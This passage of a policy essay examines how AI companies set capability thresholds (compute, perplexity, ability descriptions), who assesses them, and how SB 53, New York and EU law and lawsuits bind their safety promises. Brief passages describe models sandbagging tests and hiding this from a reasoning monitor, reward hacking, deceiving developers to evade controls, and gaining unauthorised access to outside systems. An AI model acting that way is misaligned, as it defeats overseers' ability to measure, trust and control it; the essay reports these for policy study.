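This wording describes the danger itself, so a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently, and it will not become outdated as models improve. But two experts who accepted all the same test results could still disagree about which attackers to consider and how much harm counts as severe. Suppose that in a trial of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes, 10% of novices complete a simulated attack without the model and 18% with it. Even with this precise result, Google DeepMind's definition doesn't determine whether an increase of eight percentage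 points is enough to meet the threshold.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. The September version replaced this with the looser language about severe harm. The tenfold figure was not simple to apply either, since someone would have had to estimate what an attack normally costs, but critics could try to calculate whether a model met it.

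### Rates of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on whether AI can double the rate of progress. Because progress compounds, this is a higher bar than doubling a year's growth. In Anthropic's example, the effective scale of AI training normally grows about ninefold in a year. At twice the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, so the scale would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

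A small change in the baseline can decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is twice the normal rate, or two normal years of growth in one, and a company measures 40-fold growth in a year. If normal growth is ninefold a year, the company is moving at about 1.7 times the normal rate and has not crossed the threshold. If normal growth is sixfold, two normal years come to 36-fold, so the company has crossed it.

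The company also has to show what caused the acceleration, since the threshold concerns progress caused by AI itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of general ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup began in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason at length arrived. Anyone who looked only at the index could have declared Anthropic's threshold nearly met in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to do much research. As with IQ, the distance between two scores on such an index also depends on how its designers combined the tests, so "twice as fast" is partly a result of their choices.

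The same argument has come up about Anthropic's own acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Many people credit AI coding agents for the later change, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training after OpenAI did. If so, Anthropic's progress could have doubled in speed without AI causing it. Outsiders who can see only the public scores have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

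### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that AI companies should compare their models by another measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. For example, if a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 (the cube root of their product, 1/64), so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as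 log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 in this example.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own software. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

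Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models' log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, if the logarithms are natural), although he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

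Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. So far the proposal is a general position that suggests a unit of measurement. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

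Still, a limit on perplexity doesn't require anyone to list the dangers in advance, so it could have covered automated AI research even though the early frameworks left it out. Perplexity also falls when developers find more efficient ways to pretrain a model, which a compute threshold doesn't capture. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

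Agreeing on the number would be harder than agreeing on the unit. Pachocki's window is only 0.02 wide, and models would pass through it in about seven weeks at the recent pace, compared with eleven months at the 2022–25 pace. A small measurement error could therefore determine whether a company had crossed the limit.

Companies also cannot compare their scores directly. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity without improving their predictions. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens,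 but they would also need to test both models on the same text, and each company currently uses its own.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

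His first objection is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Japanese news site oaoage collected some of his figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on an index of general ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
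| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz found a wider gap in OpenAI's data, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

Kaplan also objects that a company could change its score by reorganising training or reformatting the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This may be a riskier way to make models more capable, since it can teach them to earn rewards in ways their developers never intended. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites a further point from Kaplan's post, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods and might then leap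 ahead once it was lifted.

Compute thresholds share only some of these weaknesses. California's threshold includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under it by moving work from pretraining to that stage. But it does not account for gains in efficiency, as Anthropic's models below 10^26 show. A loss threshold accounts for efficient pretraining but not for reinforcement learning. Using both would leave fewer gaps than using either alone, though a company that became more efficient at reinforcement learning could still avoid both thresholds.

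Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This answers Mowshowitz's complaint, made a few days earlier, that Anthropic had failed to name a concrete alternative. Using several measures makes it harder to game any one of them, but unless the companies agree beforehand on what happens when the measures conflict, each can cite whichever result suits it. Both companies also have a stake in the choice of measure. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI's measure leaves it out, while a careless comparison of perplexity would make Anthropic appear closer to the limit than it is.

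### Gaming the measure and recognising the test

Kaplan's second and third objections are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. Loss has been a reliable guide to progress partly because companies had strong reasons to lower it and no reason to disguise it. Under a limit, a company close to the threshold would benefit if its model seemed worse at prediction. It could, for example, leave code resembling the test passage out of the training data, so that the model predicted the passage badly but was nearly as capable at everything else.

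That would be cheating, and an inspector might catch it. Objecting is much harder when a company responds to a limit on pretraining by spending more on reinforcement learning, because the company would be obeying the rule as written and might even believe it was being careful.

Models can distort a measurement even when their developer is honest. Pachocki expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness", meaning that models will get better at telling when they are being tested or trained. A model that recognised xAI's restricted queries as a test could refuse them and still answer similar questions from users. A model could also do badly on purpose when it recognised a test of dangerous ability. When testers told it to, Astra usually managed to hide such deliberate failure from a monitor of its written reasoning, though that does not mean it does so unprompted. If a future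 model did, a threshold based on test scores would miss the dangerous abilities it was meant to detect.

Perplexity is less vulnerable to manipulation by the model because software calculates it directly from the model's predictions before reinforcement learning, when the model has had little training in pursuing goals. Compute does not depend on the model's behaviour at all. These measures would be hardest for a model to manipulate, but they are also the least informative about specific dangers. Testers who need that information can keep their questions secret and make the test resemble ordinary work, but they have to keep doing so as models improve.

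### Who declares that a model has reached the threshold

Most frameworks let the company decide whether its model has crossed the threshold, and the company loses money if it decides yes. An outside assessor would have less financial stake in the decision, but needs enough access to form a view.

Outsiders could see little of the evidence behind OpenAI's perplexity figures in November 2026. Cotra and Denain analysed OpenAI's published numbers and said what further data would help, but could not repeat the measurement on OpenAI's private code. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the sharp bend in the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted using only a small amount of test data. An assessor inside the company could have tested the models on a different passage and probably settled the question in days.

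METR had much better access at Anthropic that autumn, but still could not answer with certainty. It reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. When the threshold is a rate of progress, even a well-informed assessor has to make a judgement call, and the benefit of using an outside assessor is that someone other than the company makes it.

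Anthropic plans to go further and place evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how much AI research AI performs. This would help outsiders a great deal, but the company does not say that the evaluators could declare that a threshold has been reached and so oblige it to act.

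Governments could also do the checking. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. A public body does not need a company's goodwill to get its next assignment, though it may struggle to hire people who understand the evidence.

Whoever the assessor is, the company should name them before anyone suspects that a model is near the threshold, and should not be able to replace them during a dispute. The assessor also needs a deadline and the right to publish a conclusion. Publishing only whether a model has reached a threshold would help competitors far less than publishing the evidence Anthropic redacted.

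### Easy to check or close to the danger

A numerical threshold is easy to check but may miss the danger. If regulators rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations, they will spend time on some large, harmless models and overlook efficient models that may be dangerous. A description such as Google DeepMind's fits the danger better, but a company that does not want to act can nearly always find a reason to think its model falls short of it. Adding numbers to the description helps only if they measure the right thing, and nobody yet knows how many points novices' laboratory scores would have to improve to indicate a serious risk of an attack.

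Companies could combine the two. They could commit to bringing in the outside assessor within, say, 30 days of a model crossing the numerical threshold. The assessor would then judge whether the model had the described ability, and if the assessor could not rule it out, the company would have to take the promised action. OpenAI already applied that standard to Astra, although it made the judgement itself.

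A numerical threshold would sometimes delay harmless models, and a company could still try to stay just below it. Using several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an assessment, would make that harder. The thresholds could also be set low, because a false alarm at this stage would usually lead to an assessment rather than a halt in training.

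## When law holds companies to their published words

A company can make a safety promise voluntarily and still acquire a legal duty to keep it. Privacy policies are the clearest precedent. In the 1990s no general American law required websites to have one, but many companies published them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then brought cases against companies that used personal data in ways their policies ruled out, arguing that a company deceives customers when it breaks its policy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an order from one of these cases.

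AI companies' safety promises could become binding in the same way. Investors may also be able to sue a company that misled them about its safety work. A promise can become binding when a customer agrees to it in a contract, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's limits on Claude. A legislature can also require companies to follow whatever policies they publish, as California did in 2025.

Whichever law applies, someone has to prove that the company's conduct differed from its words. If the company promised an outside test before each release and skipped one, a single document may be enough to prove it. If it promised to be careful, a court must first decide how careful it had to be, and many cases about such promises end before it does.

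### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's online archive of AI laws has the full text (*California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

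Each of them must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier safety framework. The words "comply with" make a voluntary policy legally binding. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the protections it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. The act does not dictate where the thresholds should be or what must happen at them, so a company could comply fully with a threshold that no model will reach for years.

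The duties also apply only to models trained with more compute than the threshold, so they do not seem to cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than that in 2026.

A large developer must publish a report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. This closes most of the gap that Google used in 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" and published the model card weeks later. Under the act, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have argued that it released the experimental model for evaluation, but that would be hard to defend when anyone could use the model in a free app.

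The act also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could read it later.

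Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Most of it applies only if someone was hurt or the harm was catastrophic, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One clause requires neither and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could argue over whether even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face qualified.

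Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. An earlier version of the act allowed $10 million, and the good-faith exemption was also a late change, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Private parties have no right to sue for noncompliance, according to the National Law Review, so a campaigner who spots a breach has to rely on the Attorney General to act on a complaint.

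#### Protection for whistleblowers

Staff have stronger rights under SB 53 than campaigners do. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Employers can usually give some other reason for a dismissal, and this demanding standard makes that defense harder to establish. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation.

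The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or nonprofit evaluators such as METR, so the provision would not protect the kind of communication that Tomek Korbak says led OpenAI to dismiss him. Employees who win can get only a court order and their legal fees under the act, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025).

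Other employees can use an older California law that protects people who report violations of any law. Since the start of 2026, an engineer at a large developer who says the company is ignoring its own framework is reporting a possible breach of state law, whereas before it was a complaint about company policy. A precise framework also helps the engineer, who can quote the sentence the company broke.

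### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use the new law within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For models at that level, the framework called for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

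Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

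The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

The watchdog's last point seems the strongest. OpenAI narrowed the duty in a report about the model the duty applied to. If a company can reinterpret a clause on release day, a legal duty to follow that clause does little to restrain it. SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify a "material modification" within 30 days, but OpenAI presented its reading as a clarification, and the act gives no way to tell a clarification from a modification.

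OpenAI could also argue in its defence that, according to its system card, it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High and was treating it as High to be cautious. But OpenAI also wrote in the card that the rating activated "the associated safeguards", which might itself be misleading if those included the disputed safeguards. The good-faith exemption could protect OpenAI against that charge. It would not help with the main charge, that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, because the exemption covers what a company states, and a company that honestly misreads its framework has still failed to comply with it.

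The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not seem to have announced any result. From 2027 it must publish yearly summaries of the reports it gets from covered employees, but it does not have to do so for complaints from outsiders. The Midas Project may therefore never learn whether officials rejected its reading of the clause, accepted it but thought the breach too minor to pursue, or did not examine the complaint.

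In July, after the Hugging Face incident, the same critics returned to the framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model responsible looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. Both could respond quickly because OpenAI had published a definition.

### New York and the European Union

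Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a general ban on releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Before the signing, MultiState (2025) suggested that two similar laws might better survive a federal attempt to override them.

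The original ban would have applied to a company with a weak framework no matter what it had promised. Under the amended act, as in California, that company's duties depend largely on what it chooses to write.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they have promised to. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements.

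| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Is there a safety duty beyond the framework? | Very little | Very little after the amendments | Yes, to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission |
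| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 |

For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million. The code is also stricter about content. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model has not yet reached. The company must give the full framework to the Commission, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. European officials may therefore hold a company to precise terms that campaigners never see.

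Federal law could change the American half of this table. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a Pentagon contract could release a company from part of its duty. A July draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost as California does but also includes help with cyber weapons.

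### Specific claims and puffery

Older laws against deception also apply to AI companies, and they favour precise statements even more strongly. "Puffery" is the legal term for praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that, taken alone, the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was an opinion that nobody could prove false. A claim that the dough was never frozen, however, would have to be true. Similarly, the FTC's policy since 1983 has been generally to ignore exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

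Investors face the same obstacle, since they have to show that a company misstated a material fact. Shareholders of the health insurer Cigna sued over its statements about integrity and following the law after regulators found serious failures in its Medicare business. In 2019, an appeals court called these statements "a textbook example of puffery". After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's claims about safety, which included published accident rates that it said were better than the industry's. A judge let that case go ahead.

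A promise is harder to attack than a statement of fact, because breaking it later does not make it a lie. A plaintiff usually has to show that the company never meant to keep it. This would have made it very difficult to use deception law against Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, which the company announced openly and explained. Applied to statements by AI companies, the law would probably work like this:

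| Statement | What someone suing would have to show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is committed to AI "safety and responsibility" | Probably nothing would be enough, since this is puffery |
| OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in certain tests | That the figure was wrong, or that the company left out something that made it misleading |
| Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for capability research in its first 14 days | That Anthropic did not intend to do this when it announced it |
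| Anthropic has followed that 14-day rule (an invented report) | That it used a model earlier |

The invented report in the last row would be easier to enforce than the promise above it. Campaigners who win a promise would therefore benefit from asking for regular public reports on whether the company has kept it, because a false report creates legal risk even if the promise did not.

### The federal investigation

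In mid-October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes the subpoenas as part of a probe that the agency began that summer. The demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what it knew, and specific marketing claims will give them more to compare.

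The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no claims about them. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This might be difficult to prove when the main victims so far have been other organisations whose computers the models broke into.

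Such subpoenas gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so they are not accusations. On the day the FTC sent them, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Public enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company began presenting its shares to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, notes that Anthropic had warned in its share filing of disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC said people at other AI companies also received demands, but did not name them. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over its limits on military use. A company in that position may fear that publishing precise safety claims will give hostile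 officials more to test.

### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

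Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' warnings rather than their promises. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The plaintiffs allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their models and have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. Such remarks are too vague to count as commitments, but they can be evidence that a company knew of a danger.

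The plaintiffs face several difficulties. A private party can use this law only if it lost money or property because of the practice, although California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice. Judges may also decline cases that would require them to make complicated economic policy, as a freeze on frontier AI would on a very large scale. A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would still have to specify in an order which models the companies must stop developing, which would require the kind of threshold that the companies have struggled to define.

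A narrower suit might have a better chance. California's courts often let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge a breach of another statute, even one that gives them no right to sue. SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for the Attorney General, but an organisation that could show a loss might ask a judge to order a company to follow its own published framework. It is not settled whether SB 53 allows this. A plaintiff would want a clause as definite as the one the Midas Project relied on.

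### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus (Form S-1), filed on 26 October, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as they get better at concealing their behaviour, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

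These warnings do not oblige Anthropic to do anything about the risks. Companies publish them mainly to protect themselves, since a shareholder who was told of a danger cannot easily claim that the company hid it. The incentive is especially strong in an initial public offering. Investors can sue over a materially false registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and the legal protection Congress gave to companies' forecasts does not cover these offerings.

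A warning can mislead if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2021, an appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had warned of security problems in general terms while allegedly knowing of a real one. Anthropic seems to have taken care to avoid this. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that in one case a model had reached an individual's personal information.

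The company was less definite about how it would address the risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, its directors have a legal duty to balance that purpose against profit and the interests of people the company affects. This broad commitment has limited legal force, because only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce it, and courts will accept almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could sensibly choose.

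Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He read the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, the company unilaterally delayed training its next model. Perhaps it had changed its mind, or perhaps its lawyers had not wanted a legally sensitive document to mention a step it might not take.

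### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Suppose one company promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, and another promises to take biological risks seriously. Each then releases a model without outside testing. Under SB 53, the first has failed to comply with its framework and could have to pay a penalty, while the second has probably done nothing unlawful. If a law punishes companies only for breaking their published commitments, they can comply by weakening those commitments, so the first company's lawyers may well recommend deleting the promise.

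The November lawsuit creates a similar incentive to stop warning people. An executive who sees a colleague's frank estimate of the danger quoted in a complaint may decide not to share their own. Securities law creates the opposite incentive, at least for companies that sell shares to the public, because hiding a known risk from investors also exposes them to liability.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 partly fits the worry about vague promises. The company wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the California law and other legal requirements. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic says the Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy", even where it goes beyond the law or differs from it. If the courts accept this separation between the two documents, Anthropic can miss a target in its best-known safety policy without breaching the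 duty to comply.

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. The Attorney General could argue that a company cannot exempt such a document from the law by calling it voluntary. The ban on misleading statements applies either way, because it covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, whether or not the statement appears in a framework.

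The separation also has an innocent explanation. If Anthropic could be penalized for breaking any commitment in an ambitious policy, it might remove the ambitious parts. Keeping a second document lets it publish goals it is not sure of meeting, such as those in its safety roadmap. The public then has to work out which promises are legally binding.

Other changes in wording around the time of the law point in the same direction, though none of them proves that the law was the cause:

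| Company | Change | Date | Could SB 53 explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Replaced a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack with looser language about severe harm | September 2025 | Possibly, since the bill was nearly law |
| Anthropic | Withdrew its duty to pause | February 2026 | Not very well, since it already had a separate document for the law |
| OpenAI | Left the duty to halt out of the framework it wrote for regulators | May 2026 | Plausibly, although the duty remains in its Preparedness Framework |

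OpenAI's case is the most suggestive evidence that legal enforcement leads companies to promise less. In February a watchdog cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to accuse the company of breaking the law, and three months later OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes that left out the framework's most demanding promise. But Europe's power to issue fines was also about to take effect, so OpenAI had reason to write something for regulators anyway. Anthropic attributed its own rewrite to competition and the difficulty of measuring thresholds, both of which would have existed without SB 53.

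Some evidence points the other way, since the act's list of topics probably encouraged the fuller frameworks that five large developers have published since December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found these frameworks weak, as one would expect from a law that requires companies to address a subject but not to promise anything definite about it.

The one-million-dollar penalty is also unlikely to make a company keep an expensive promise, and it gives the company little reason to delete one. Anthropic raised about 80,000 times that amount in its share offering. Lawyers probably worry more about an official finding that the company broke the law, which shareholders and customers could use in larger cases.

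### Setting a minimum by statute

Legislators can reduce the reward for vagueness by deciding what a framework must contain. SB 53 does this weakly. California Assembly committee amendments added capability thresholds, and the final act requires companies to describe how they define and assess them. But the successive drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators also removed requirements for companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to have an independent auditor check each year whether they had followed their plans. The final act requires only a description of how a company "approaches" each topic.

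Banking shows how much more specific a minimum can be. Since 2009 American regulators have offered banks a standard form for privacy notices. It lists common reasons for sharing personal data, and for each one a bank using the form must state, yes or no, whether it shares the data and whether the customer can refuse. An equivalent for AI could ask whether an outside body tests each model before release, whether the company will stop training at a stated threshold, and who can overrule that decision. The answers would be public, though a company could still answer no.

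A legislature that writes detailed requirements may lock a poor test into law or miss a danger that nobody has thought of. A general duty that applies whatever a company has promised would cover such dangers. New York's original ban on unreasonable risk was one such duty. Ordinary negligence law imposes another, since people injured by a company's carelessness can sue it regardless of what it has published. But negligence cases usually come after the injury, so they are a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

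A smaller reform would require courts to read unclear passages in a company's framework against the company. Courts often read unclear contracts against the party that wrote them, because that party could have been clearer. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act itself liberally, but it has no rule for unclear passages in a framework. If SB 53 had included this rule, OpenAI would have weakened its own case by calling its safeguard clause ambiguous.
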